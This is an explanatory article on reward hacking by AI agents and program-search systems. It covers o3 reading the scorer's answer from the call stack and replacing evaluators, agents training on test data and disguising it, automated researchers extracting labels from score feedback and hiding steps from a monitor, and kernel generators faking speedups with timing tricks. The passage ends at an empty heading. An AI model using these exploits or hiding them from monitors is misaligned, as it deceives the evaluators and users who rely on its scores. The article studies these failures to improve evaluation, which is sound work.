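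METR searched for cheating more thoroughly on RE-Bench than on HCAST. On RE-Bench, staff identified suspiciously high scores and then read every run on the three affected tasks. HCAST scores can't go above 1, so METR used another language model to flag suspicious runs for staff to review. The different methods probably can't explain the 43-fold difference in detected cheating between the two benchmarks. When METR tried both methods on an earlier model's RE-Bench runs, checking high scores found three real cases and the monitoring model found four, including two that both methods caught.

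METR's reward-hacking rates include failed attempts. On a task about programming-contest problems, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from the machine. No answers were stored there, but METR still counted these runs as reward hacking. METR tries to exclude successful exploits from its published capability results.

### The kernel and the copied weights

One RE-Bench task is to write a fast kernel that computes prefix sums, replacing each number in a list with the running total, so 3, 1, 4 becomes 3, 4, 8. The scorer computes the correct result, times the agent's kernel and compares the two outputs.

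o3's kernel took the correct result from the scorer. When one Python function calls another, the first one pauses and its variables stay in memory. Python keeps track of the paused functions in a list known as the call stack, which a running function can inspect. o3's code went back through the stack until it found the scorer's answer, and returned that.

The code also disabled synchronisation, the step in which Python waits for the GPU to finish, so the timer could stop too early. The kernel appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

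Some of the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels also returned an answer that the reference had computed, but an ordinary bug could explain those. o3's code searched the call stack for the scorer's answer, which doesn't happen by accident. In a comment, o3 described the code as an "Ultra-fast solution for the Kaggle scorer" and explained that it runs a real GPU kernel whenever it can't find the answer. Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions, so o3 may have mistaken the task for one.

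In other runs, o3 tampered with the check. It once returned an object that PyTorch would treat as equal to anything. In the programming-contest task, it replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success.

Another RE-Bench task involves fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the goal as making a fine-tuning script faster without changing its behaviour. The score is the logarithm of the time the script takes to train on 1,000 examples, so a lower score is better.

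To check that the behaviour is the same, the scorer compares the trained model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with those from the original script. In a later version of the task, a solution was valid if

Σ |wᵢ − wᵢ*| < 5.3,

where wᵢ are the new weights and wᵢ* the expected ones. An honest solution might make better use of the GPUs. The exploit skips training and copies the expected weights, which makes the sum exactly zero. If training takes 300 seconds and copying takes 5, the score falls from 5.7 to 1.6 (in natural logarithms). The resulting script is useless, because anyone with new training data has no finished weights to copy.

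### What o3 said, and what instructions changed

METR asked o3 ten times whether one of o3's exploit plans matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its conduct was fine.

An answer given afterwards shows that o3 could recognise cheating, but not that it had thought about the user's wishes while writing the code. Its private reasoning is better evidence of what it planned. METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on a subset of 2,752 earlier queries. OpenAI then shared the 15 highest-scoring pieces of reasoning and ten random ones. In the highest-scoring pieces, o3 reasoned about its exploits much as it described them in its output.

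METR also added instructions to the fine-tuning prompt, ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first reply contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. It may not have believed that story, since METR admits it was rather contrived.

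In December 2025, a software engineer repeated the fine-tuning experiment as a one-week project for a course run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation. A language model judged that o3 had cheated in all ten runs with the original prompt. It didn't help to add that o3 had to train its own model and couldn't just copy the reference, or to rewrite the whole prompt with an explicit rule against copying.

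The engineer then added a warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, and o3 cheated in only three of ten runs. If the warning had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about three times in 1,000. The cheating increased again with a final version written like a message to a colleague.

The instructions that failed only told o3 what the user wanted, while the one that worked threatened its score. That would make sense if o3 was working for the score and gave the user's wishes little weight. But the comparison covered one task with ten runs per prompt, and the engineer had tested the judge on only a few examples.

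### Planning in place of selection

In a population search, a model can write an exploit by accident and selection will keep it. Selection can't explain the 14 replies in which o3 planned to cheat, because they were its first replies, written before it had received a score. The idea must have come from the task description or from training. METR thinks o3 learned in training that exploits earn reward, and kept the habit in tests where its score earns no reward.

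An agent can also study the scorer before attempting the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was asked to train a classifier and report its accuracy. The model read the program that would check its submission and found that it never loaded the classifier. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file. The submission passed every automated check. In its reasoning, the model described this as prioritizing a valid submission in the time available. Across all the models Thaman tested, 72% of exploiting runs included an explicit rationale of this sort.

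METR reported in August 2026 that the agents that misbehaved in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed mostly motivated by learning about the scorer.

Cheating is much easier to catch when a model states its plans, but developers can't rely on those statements. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor detects an exploit may teach it to use exploits the monitor misses.

### Training on the test questions

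By 2026, researchers were giving agents much larger tasks. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be a useful assistant. The agent had ten hours on one H100 GPU to maximize the model's score on one benchmark. Four base models and seven benchmarks gave 28 combinations, which *TrainExplorer* (2026) reused in November to test newer agents.

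The agent could search the internet and run the scoring script as often as it liked. The rules prohibited it from training on the test data, changing the scoring script or starting from any other model. Afterwards, a language model checked the agent's code for signs of training on test data or using a forbidden model. Flagged runs got the untrained model's score.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions scored 51.1%.

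In an audit of the more recently tested agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of training on test data across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a comment that this was to "overfit to GPQA". Opus 4.6 once tried to hide that it had copied problems from the coding test HumanEval by adding `_custom` to the function names, but it left the logic and test cases unchanged. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model, and admitted this in a note in its script.

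Other cases could have been mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the test data of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. The dataset's public page labels that data "train", and the agent often failed to recognise it as test data.

This matters for one of the paper's main results, in which the same agent trained a model to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for the developer's version. The 89% presumably comes from a run that the judge cleared, since a flagged run would have received the untrained model's score. But the agent trained on BFCL's test data when working with three of the four base models, so that run deserves a careful check.

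Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, or 14%. Eight of them were in its 12 HumanEval runs, and Opus 4.6 never contaminated the training data of SmolLM3, one of the four base models. If each flag came from a separate run, Opus 4.6 trained on test data in eight of its nine HumanEval runs with the other three models.

The data from Rank and colleagues give little support to their suggestion that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The highest-scoring agent, Opus 4.6, was also flagged for cheating most often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. Kimi K2.5 scored only 10.3% but cheated on four benchmarks, so at least four of its 28 runs involved cheating, which is also 14%. Opus 4.6 had more flags partly because it had three times as many runs.

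### Rules, logs and open research loops

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) used the same set-up but removed the four rules that prohibited particular ways of cheating. Claude cheated in four of five runs on HumanEval. In two of these, it raised the smallest base model's score to 86.0% and 99.4% in two hours. With the rules in place, a ten-hour run had reached 53.0%.

NIST, the US standards agency, counts training on the test data as cheating, even when no rule forbids it and the agent might therefore reasonably think it is allowed. The agency is concerned with whether an evaluation measures what the evaluator intended.

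The same researchers found no cheating in autoresearch, an open-source research loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to VentureBeat, the agent edits a training script, trains a small language model for about five minutes and measures the model's error on validation text. It keeps the edit if the error falls and undoes it otherwise. After two days and about 700 edits, Karpathy's agent had found roughly 20 improvements, which also worked on larger models.

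Prasad and colleagues ran the loop with five different agents, and none of them cheated, even when told to achieve impossible results or told that funding depended on the outcome. They credit the loop's strict instructions, which include logging every experiment. When they added a logging instruction to the version of the benchmark that had no rules, cheating fell from two of three runs to none, but with so few runs the drop could easily be chance.

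The larger experiment used three small prediction tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. The agents had to log their experiments, but language-model judges still labeled the runs as reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. Agents cheated about as often when asked to assess the validity of each experiment (56.3% of runs) as when not asked (55.6%).

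Part of the 57.1% is debatable. In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user, and the number to predict is

y = β·x + bₑ + noise.

Here β·x is the part an agent can predict from the row's features x, and bₑ is a fixed offset for entity e. The same entities appear in the training data and the visible test, so an agent can estimate bₑ by averaging an entity's earlier values. The hidden data contain only new entities, which have no earlier values to average.

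Using what you know about a returning user is good practice if the system will keep serving the same users. The goal in the basic prompt was the lowest error, and nothing in it ruled this out, so the runs in which the prompt included a warning against such shortcuts are better evidence of cheating. The rate in those runs was 54.0%, only 6.2 percentage points below the rate without the warning.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

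Keeping the test answers off the agent's machine prevents the simplest kinds of copying, but the score itself can reveal them. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working at Anthropic on a problem in AI alignment. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned the share of the performance gap they had recovered:

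PGR = (s − w) / (c − w).

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s is the strong model's accuracy with the agent's method. If w is 60%, c is 80% and s is 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The agents worked out correct labels from this number. When an agent changes one prediction and resubmits, the score rises if the new prediction is right and falls if it is wrong. With 1,000 test questions and the accuracies above, correcting one prediction raises the PGR by 0.005. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about, which could add at most 0.025 in this example, but with unlimited submissions an agent could recover every label.

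The agents also trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the best result. In an extreme case, an agent used the winning model to train the next generation and repeated the process. This was a small population search, which risks selecting models that scored well by chance.

On the coding dataset, where the task was to judge whether programs were correct, agents wrote tests and ran the programs on them. This gives accurate labels but no insight into how to learn from a weaker model. On the maths dataset, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right.

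Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same exploits.

The main result came from a third dataset, about people's preferences between chatbot answers, which was harder to exploit. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two researchers who had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods. The agents could query that score too, so 0.97 is not a held-out result. Of two agent methods tested on the maths and coding data, one worked on both and the other failed on coding. One of the best methods was also tested on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

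The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), had much stronger safeguards. Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small models to behave better in ten respects, such as being less deceptive. The agents submitted the trained model itself and never saw the test questions. A monitor had to approve each method's code before it ran, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing one further benchmark.

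Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts from these runs, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Some agents built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the monitor. Others resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best score from ten identical submissions will be about 0.03 too high on average.

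The true number of attempts may be higher, since the monitor was the same model as the agents and could have missed some. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its reasoning.

Making many attempts inflates the top score even when none of them exploits the evaluator. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their comparison with human researchers, where the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. The benchmark the agents never saw is a fairer test, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten of its problems.

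## Kernel generators trained on measured speed

METR thinks o3 learned in training that exploits earn reward. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training runs, but three groups that trained models to write GPU kernels have described the exploits that appeared in their own work.

All three used reinforcement learning. A model writes kernels, an evaluator scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to write kernels like the high-scoring ones. The AI CUDA Engineer and the Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the programs their language models wrote, not the models themselves.

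### CUDA-L1 and the second stream

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, to speed up the 250 KernelBench tasks. They first trained it on 2,105 working kernels from six language models, and then on working kernels of its own. In the last stage, they rewarded speed. Each prompt included earlier kernels with their speedups, and the model was asked to explain the differences before writing a new one. CUDA-L1 therefore used an archive of earlier kernels as well as updating the model's weights.

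The team measured each kernel for 30 minutes on its own GPU and repeated the measurement on a second GPU if the speedup was above 3x. This reduces random error, but not the error from a flawed timer, which is the same on every run and every GPU.

The flaw involved streams, the queues from which a GPU takes its jobs. Jobs in one stream run in order, but jobs in different streams can run at the same time. KernelBench's timer put a start marker in the main stream, ran the candidate, and then put an end marker in the main stream. The GPU recorded when it reached each marker.

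Some of CUDA-L1's kernels created a second stream and did their work there. This left the main stream with little to do between the two timing markers, so the GPU reached the end marker almost at once. The timing code waited for every stream to finish, but only after it had placed the end marker. Li and colleagues fixed this by making the main stream wait for the other streams before reaching the end marker.

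Eighty-two of the 250 kernels (32.8%) exploited the flaw, which raised the apparent overall speedup to 18x. If the other 168 averaged about 3x, these 82 must have averaged nearly 50x.

A second stream can have a legitimate purpose, since running independent operations side by side can save time. Li and colleagues list stream management among the ten most common optimisations in CUDA-L1's code. The model may have started using streams to save time, and the faulty timer would then have inflated their reward far beyond their real benefit. The explanations the model wrote before each kernel would be the place to look for evidence of intent.

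### From 17.7x to 3.12x

*CUDA-L1* published the inflated figure in an earlier abstract, which its Hugging Face page still shows. That abstract gives an average speedup of 17.7x and a peak of 449x. The current abstract gives an average of 3.12x, a median of 1.42x and a peak of 120x.

The team writes in the current paper that it discovered the flaw in its own experiments. An outside tester writes on the Hugging Face page that several people had tried the published kernels and found serious timing errors, including a failure to synchronise streams. The team replied that it had fixed the problem. It is unclear who noticed the flaw first.

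The tester also complained that the baselines were weak. Some of CUDA-L1's programs used CUDA graphs, a standard feature that records a series of GPU jobs and replays them with less overhead, while the PyTorch reference did not. After correcting the timing and removing such built-in features, the tester found speedups below 1.5x on all five problems they tried.

The team later added a comparison in which the reference also used CUDA graphs. The median speedup was 1.20x, and 147 of 229 programs beat this reference by more than 1%. By the same measure, 226 of 250 programs beat the ordinary reference.

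The remaining peak of 120x comes from a task whose output is always zero. Its reference runs a 3D convolution, then replaces every positive and every negative value with zero. CUDA-L1's program skips the convolution and returns stored zeros. DeepReinforce's own blog post, *CUDA-L1* (2025), calls this the most impressive speedup. Like the AI CUDA Engineer's softmax kernel, the program is correct for every input.

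CUDA-L1 also got a 64x speedup on the diagonal-matrix task with one line of ordinary PyTorch. Without these two tasks, the average would be about 2.4x.

### Saved results and smaller problems

Some of CUDA-L1's programs saved each result under the memory address of its input and returned that result whenever a later input had the same address. PyTorch reuses memory, so a different input can have the same address as an earlier one, which makes the saved result wrong. Li and colleagues say a few of these programs passed anyway because the error was within the tolerance. Such a program could also pass if every test input happened to have a new address, and it would look very fast if the timer reused one input.

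Other programs reduced the sizes that define a task, such as the number of inputs in a batch, which left less to compute. GitHub users found another exploit, in which a program returned a stand-in for the result and did the computation only when something read the stand-in. By then the timer had stopped, and the correctness check still got the right numbers.

The prompt prohibited saved results and changes to the task's sizes. The team also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, inspect the code whenever the reward jumped. This checker received the three most similar exploits from a growing database and caught over 60% of cases.

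A 60% detection rate is low for use in training. If a model tries an exploit ten times and the checker has an independent 60% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%. Each success makes the model more likely to try again.

Other developers have reused the checks from CUDA-L2, the team's later project. The start-up Wafer adopted most of them, but a faulty kernel for AMD's GPUs still passed. Wafer's staff caught it because the score looked wrong. The checks ran each kernel several times to compare its timings but discarded the outputs. Wafer added a test that the outputs agree from run to run.

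### Why training reinforces a copied answer

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler kind of exploit in *Kevin*. They were training models to write CUDA kernels for 180 KernelBench tasks, and their early experiments used small models such as a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. These models often submitted programs that ran PyTorch's code instead of a working kernel. Some copied the reference program, some put a broken kernel inside a `try` statement with PyTorch's version as the fallback, and others defined a new program that inherited the reference's code.

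Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't write a correct kernel, answers that exploit the evaluator are probably the only ones that earn any reward. The training method then gives that reward more weight.

They gave an incorrect kernel a score of 0 and a correct one a score of 0.3 plus its speedup. A copy of the reference is correct and has a speedup of about 1, so it gets 1.3. In single-turn training, the simpler of their two methods, the model makes 16 attempts at each task, and the procedure turns each score r into an advantage:

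A = (r − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, roughly in proportion to its size.

If 15 attempts fail and score 0, and one copies the reference and scores 1.3, the mean is about 0.08 and the standard deviation is about 0.31. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, with unrounded values, gives the copy an advantage of 3.87 and each failure −0.26.

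The copy's advantage of 3.87 doesn't depend on how fast it runs. If it ran at a tenth of the reference's speed, its score would fall to 0.4, but the mean and standard deviation would shrink in proportion, leaving the advantage unchanged. If all 16 attempts failed, every score would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the task. On tasks that are too hard for the model, exploits can therefore supply the whole training signal.

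The table shows what happens to a single copy as the model gets better at writing real kernels.

| Honest correct kernels | Their speedup | Failures | Advantage of each honest kernel | Advantage of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 15 | none | +3.87 |
| 6 | 1.5x | 9 | +1.21 | +0.63 |
| 12 | 1.5x | 3 | +0.53 | −0.19 |
| 12 | 0.5x | 3 | +0.34 | +1.77 |

With 12 honest kernels at a 1.5x speedup, training discourages the copy. If those kernels are correct but slower than PyTorch, the copy still gets the largest advantage. Training therefore discourages copying only when the model can write correct kernels that are faster than the program it could copy.

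Baronio and colleagues responded by scoring any answer 0 if it contained PyTorch's ready-made network operations, a `try` or `except` statement, or the word `pass`, which the inheriting programs used. They also ran each candidate before the reference, so that the candidate couldn't reuse the reference's memory. They switched to a stronger base model, QwQ-32B, which could solve enough tasks to earn reward without exploiting the evaluator.

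The finished model, Kevin, solved 82% of 100 new tasks, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B. Its average speedup was 1.10x, up from QwQ-32B's 0.53x. Both measures use the best result from 16 parallel attempts, each with eight rounds of revision.

CUDA-L1's training included another possible remedy, a cap on unusually high rewards. Li and colleagues converted each reward into standard deviations from the mean and capped the result at 1.5. They justify the limit by saying that a 1.5x speedup is already significant, but the cap applies to standard deviations, not speedups.

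Training also applies the cap before computing advantages within each group of attempts. If 15 attempts fail and one exploit succeeds, the exploit still gets a large advantage, however much the cap reduced its reward. The cap helps more when the other attempts have a range of decent scores.

### Six ways to avoid writing a kernel

In February 2026, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues at the company Makora reported in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* that they had trained a much stronger model, GPT-5, to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. The share of tasks it solved on the first attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%. Its geometric mean speedup over PyTorch's compiler rose from 0.73x to 0.81x, so its kernels were still slower on average than the compiler's output.

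They list six exploits:

| Exploit | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's operation and has no custom kernel |
| Identity kernel | Calls PyTorch's operation, then uses a custom kernel to copy the result |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and ignores its result |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs |
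| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel and never calls it |

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab had already listed the forgotten kernel among KernelBench's common exploits.

All six programs can succeed even when the timer is accurate and their answers are correct. They get around the requirement to write a useful kernel, since PyTorch can do the real computation instead.

Makora's reward may explain this pattern, because it follows an S-shaped curve that flattens at 1. A correct kernel that matches PyTorch's compiler gets about 0.55, one that is twice as fast gets 0.77, and one that is 100 times as fast gets almost 1. Faking an enormous speedup therefore adds little to a good kernel's reward, but leaving the work to PyTorch can still earn about half the maximum.

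Tehrani and colleagues used two methods to detect these exploits. First, a program looked for custom kernels in the code, then started at the main class and followed every name it mentioned. If this never led to a custom kernel, the reward was 0. Second, GPT-5 judged the code that passed this check, using descriptions of the known exploits and a category for new ones.

The paper says the first check ensures that a kernel "is actually launched during evaluation", but tracing names in the code can't establish that, because a ghost kernel's name appears there even though its branch never runs. The check should catch a baseline or forgotten kernel, but the other four types listed would usually pass, so catching most types depends on GPT-5's judgement.

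At least one of the six could be an honest mistake. In the paper's example of an unused output, the program runs an LSTM (an older kind of network for sequences), applies a final layer with a custom kernel, and returns the LSTM's internal state instead of that layer's result. But the LSTM reference that DeepReinforce prints, written in ordinary PyTorch, also computes a final layer, ignores the result and returns the internal state. A model that translated such a reference line by line would produce an unused kernel without trying to deceive anyone.

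### Do stronger models exploit less?

Baronio and colleagues and Tehrani and colleagues both recommend starting with a strong base model. There is good reason to expect fewer exploits from a strong model, because its honest kernels compete with the copies in the advantage calculation, but little direct evidence for this.

Baronio and colleagues report frequent exploits with the small models and "instances" with QwQ-32B, but give no rates. QwQ-32B's exploits were also different. On tasks that combine several operations, it wrote kernels for simple ones such as ReLU and left the convolution, the part most worth speeding up, to PyTorch. The last row of the table suggests why this would raise its score. PyTorch's convolution is hard to beat, so even a model that can write a correct convolution kernel can score better by using PyTorch's.

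Tehrani and colleagues tried Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The models' rewards soon stopped rising, which the researchers attribute to the models being able to solve only a limited number of tasks. This is evidence that weak models learn little, but it doesn't measure how often they cheat.

CUDA-L1 trained DeepSeek-V3, which is about 20 times the size of QwQ-32B, and almost a third of its kernels exploited the timer. GPT-5 is stronger still, and Makora found six kinds of exploit when it trained the model, though its list gives no counts. Across the three projects, there is clearer evidence that the exploits changed than that they declined. The projects also used different rewards, rules and evaluators, so model strength is only one possible reason for the differences. A fair test would train a small and a large model on the same tasks with the same flawed evaluator, and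 track the number of exploits during training.

### Changing the weights and changing the programs

If the search doesn't change the language model, an exploit is only a program in an archive. Developers who find it can delete it and its descendants, correct the evaluator, and rescore the remaining programs.

Deleting kernels that exploited the evaluator helps much less after reinforcement learning, because training has made the model more likely to write similar ones. The model may use the same trick on a new task, even where it no longer works. To undo this, developers have to return to an earlier copy of the weights or train the model further with a corrected evaluator.

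Training can also make honest work less likely. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts are honest kernels with a 1.2x speedup, and the other exploits the timer to score 100x. There are again only two scores, so the advantages are still 3.87 for the exploit and −0.26 for each honest kernel. An archive would keep the 15 honest kernels, but here their negative advantages train the model to avoid them.

The 82 kernels that exploited CUDA-L1's timer look like the product of such a habit, since they made up about a third of all the kernels and used the same trick. But the model also saw earlier high-scoring kernels in its prompts, as it would in a search with fixed weights, so it could have copied the trick from them in some cases. Running the trained model without those examples would show how much of the habit was in the weights.

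Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on speed, but not on how often they exploited the evaluator. An evolutionary search using DeepSeek-V3 with fixed weights averaged a 1.32x speedup and beat the reference on 132 of 250 tasks. The trained version averaged 3.12x and beat it on 240. The median speedups, which extreme scores such as the 120x hardly affect, are closer, at 1.03x and 1.42x.

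## AlphaEvolve and its open-source counterparts

Like the AI CUDA Engineer, AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches over programs without retraining its language models. The two differ mainly in where the evaluator comes from. Many kernel projects share KernelBench, so when someone finds a flaw in it, the others can fix it too. Users of AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve need a new evaluator for each new problem, and the search is often that evaluator's first serious test.

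### What the user supplies

In both systems, the user marks part of a program as an "evolve block" for the language models to rewrite. The rest of the program should stay as it is.

Bérczi used AlphaEvolve in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) to look for a function that ranks singularities, the points where a geometric shape isn't smooth. Revising the set-up until its scoring matched the mathematical goal took more time than any other part of the work.

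In their study of 67 mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than programs that write one down directly. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. A single call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects. If the evaluator has a gap, the search may find it even if the model didn't write the program to look for one.

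### A list with a false length

The interview study *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that AlphaEvolve had created its own list type and redefined "length" for it.

A few lines of Python are enough to do this. A program can define a type of list whose length is always 1,000 and return one that holds ten points. If the evaluator counts the points with Python's `len` function, it gets 1,000. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but this exploit doesn't require that, because the candidate's own code supplies part of the measurement. In one of METR's tests, o3 similarly returned an object that PyTorch would treat as equal to anything. Counting the points one by one, or accepting results only as plain text, would stop the list version of the exploit.

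The study calls such exploits "a frequent failure pattern" and gives no count, even though the researchers had logs of every experiment. One participant said that when they thought a run was doing well, it was often cheating.

AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a language model that checks the set-up before a run starts. Its prompt lists flaws that the AlphaEvolve team had already encountered. The researchers report that it was effective at catching common exploits in advance, but they give no figures for this either, and they admit that evidence for their simple prompt-based tools is limited. New exploits still appeared regularly during the runs, as one would expect when the agent works from a list of known flaws.

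The mathematicians relied on short trial runs, checking what each one produced and correcting the evaluator before starting again. They rarely read the programs, which could be over 1,000 lines long, and instead looked at the constructions or pictures of them. For example, a picture of ten points with a score of 1,000 would immediately reveal the exploit.

### Gaps between the test points

Georgiev and colleagues describe a flaw in which the evaluator tests a condition only at separate points. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of these points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

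A limit on the slope solves the problem, but a finer grid alone doesn't, because a function that oscillates faster can still pass. If the slope never exceeds L in size and the test points are h apart, the function can't fall more than Lh/2 below its value at the nearest test point, which is at most h/2 away. Requiring a value above Lh/2 at each test point therefore keeps the function positive in between. Here L is 20π and h is 0.1, so the value must be above about 3.14, and the cosine fails because its value is only 1.

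Rounding can cause similar trouble. A standard test problem is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. An evaluator may have to ignore tiny overlaps that come from rounding. If it ignored overlaps of up to 0.0001, every radius could grow by 0.00005, which would add 0.0013 to the sum. This is about seven times the gap between AlphaEvolve's result of 2.6358 and the 2.63599 that Ishibashi and colleagues report for their pipeline, Vesper.

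Mathematicians can check a final result much more strictly than they can check each of thousands of candidates. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns the exponent ω, where the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. AlphaEvolve improved a program that uses ordinary rounded numbers to search for as small an upper bound on ω as possible. A separate program then converted the solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything, replacing each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction. A result that depended on a rounding error would fail this check, but only after the search had spent time on it.

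Georgiev and colleagues used a second AI system to prove that one of AlphaEvolve's constructions worked in general, and a third to translate the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The result then no longer depended on AlphaEvolve's evaluator.

### Crashed servers and lucky scores

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used AlphaEvolve to search for better probe designs and, separately, for better ways to disguise harmful requests so that the team could test its defences.

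In the search for disguises, the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited this by making the prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The researchers changed the rule so that a missing response counted as a failure. GenProg's PHP tests similarly let a crash count as a pass.

They call this reward hacking unintentional, which seems reasonable because a model might lengthen a prompt just to disguise the request better. Once one prompt was long enough to cause a crash, selection would favour it and others like it.

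In the search for probe designs, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500, starting from a standard one called an attention probe. The best designs showed smaller gains on the test data than they had during the search. Kramár and colleagues think much of the early progress was luck, because a probe's training starts from random numbers and some starting points happen to work better.

With this many attempts, luck can produce a large apparent gain. If 2,500 designs were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best score would be about 3.5 standard deviations better than the average. Training each design four times and averaging the scores would halve that lead. The researchers used several training runs per design to reduce the noise. Luck may not explain the whole gap, because they also deliberately made the test data different from the search data.

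AlphaEvolve's final design still had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the attention probe. Two of the team's own designs did about as well, at 2.50% and 2.64%. The largest improvement was on attacks hidden in very long prompts. The attention probe missed 87.9% of these, while AlphaEvolve's design missed 4.8%.

That comparison is not entirely fair, because AlphaEvolve's score during the search included some long-prompt data, which the main comparison reserved for the final evaluation. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the design also did well with another model and other data. But the plain attention probe did equally well in that test, so the test doesn't show whether the gain on long prompts came partly from the extra data.

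Late in the run, the best programs contained odd comments about ideas like "Holographic Attention". The researchers suspect the comments came from a prompt that asked for a crazy idea. Comments can be evidence of what a model was trying to do, as o3's were, but in a long search they may only reflect the wording of a prompt.

### The cache that kept everything

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of evaluator exploitation in OpenEvolve. When a language model processes a long prompt, it stores numbers called keys and values for every token (a word or part of a word) in a KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy is a rule for choosing which tokens to drop from the cache.

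The team wanted a policy that could drop most of the cache without making the model's answers much worse. Each candidate policy scores every token and keeps the top k, where k is the cache budget. The evaluator then scores the model on RULER, a test of long-prompt tasks with a maximum of 100.

The starting program picked the tokens with this line:

`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

`np.argpartition` returns the positions of all the tokens, with the k highest-scoring ones last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those k. If the scores are 5, 1, 9 and 3 and the budget is two tokens, the line returns positions 0 and 2, counting from 0. Without `[-k:]`, it returns all four positions.

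In two of four runs, the language model removed the slice `[-k:]`, so the resulting policies kept the whole cache. The evaluator measured only answer quality and never checked that the returned set fit the budget, so the policies passed. In the final evaluation, which required dropping 88% of the cache, both policies scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache.

This was suspiciously close, so Poudel and colleagues checked which tokens the policies had kept. After they restored the missing code, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0, while the best existing method in the comparison scored 70.6. One policy was roughly competitive and the other was far worse, but the exploit had given them the same score. The exploit also left the search with no signal for improving the policies, because token scores make no difference when every token is kept.

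The model did not need to understand the evaluator to do this. Leaving out five characters is an easy mistake, and keeping the whole cache preserves the answers very well. The researchers fixed the flaw by requiring exactly k different, valid positions and rejecting any other output as invalid. Giving such outputs a lower score would have been riskier, because a policy that keeps everything might still outscore valid ones.

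### Edits outside the markers

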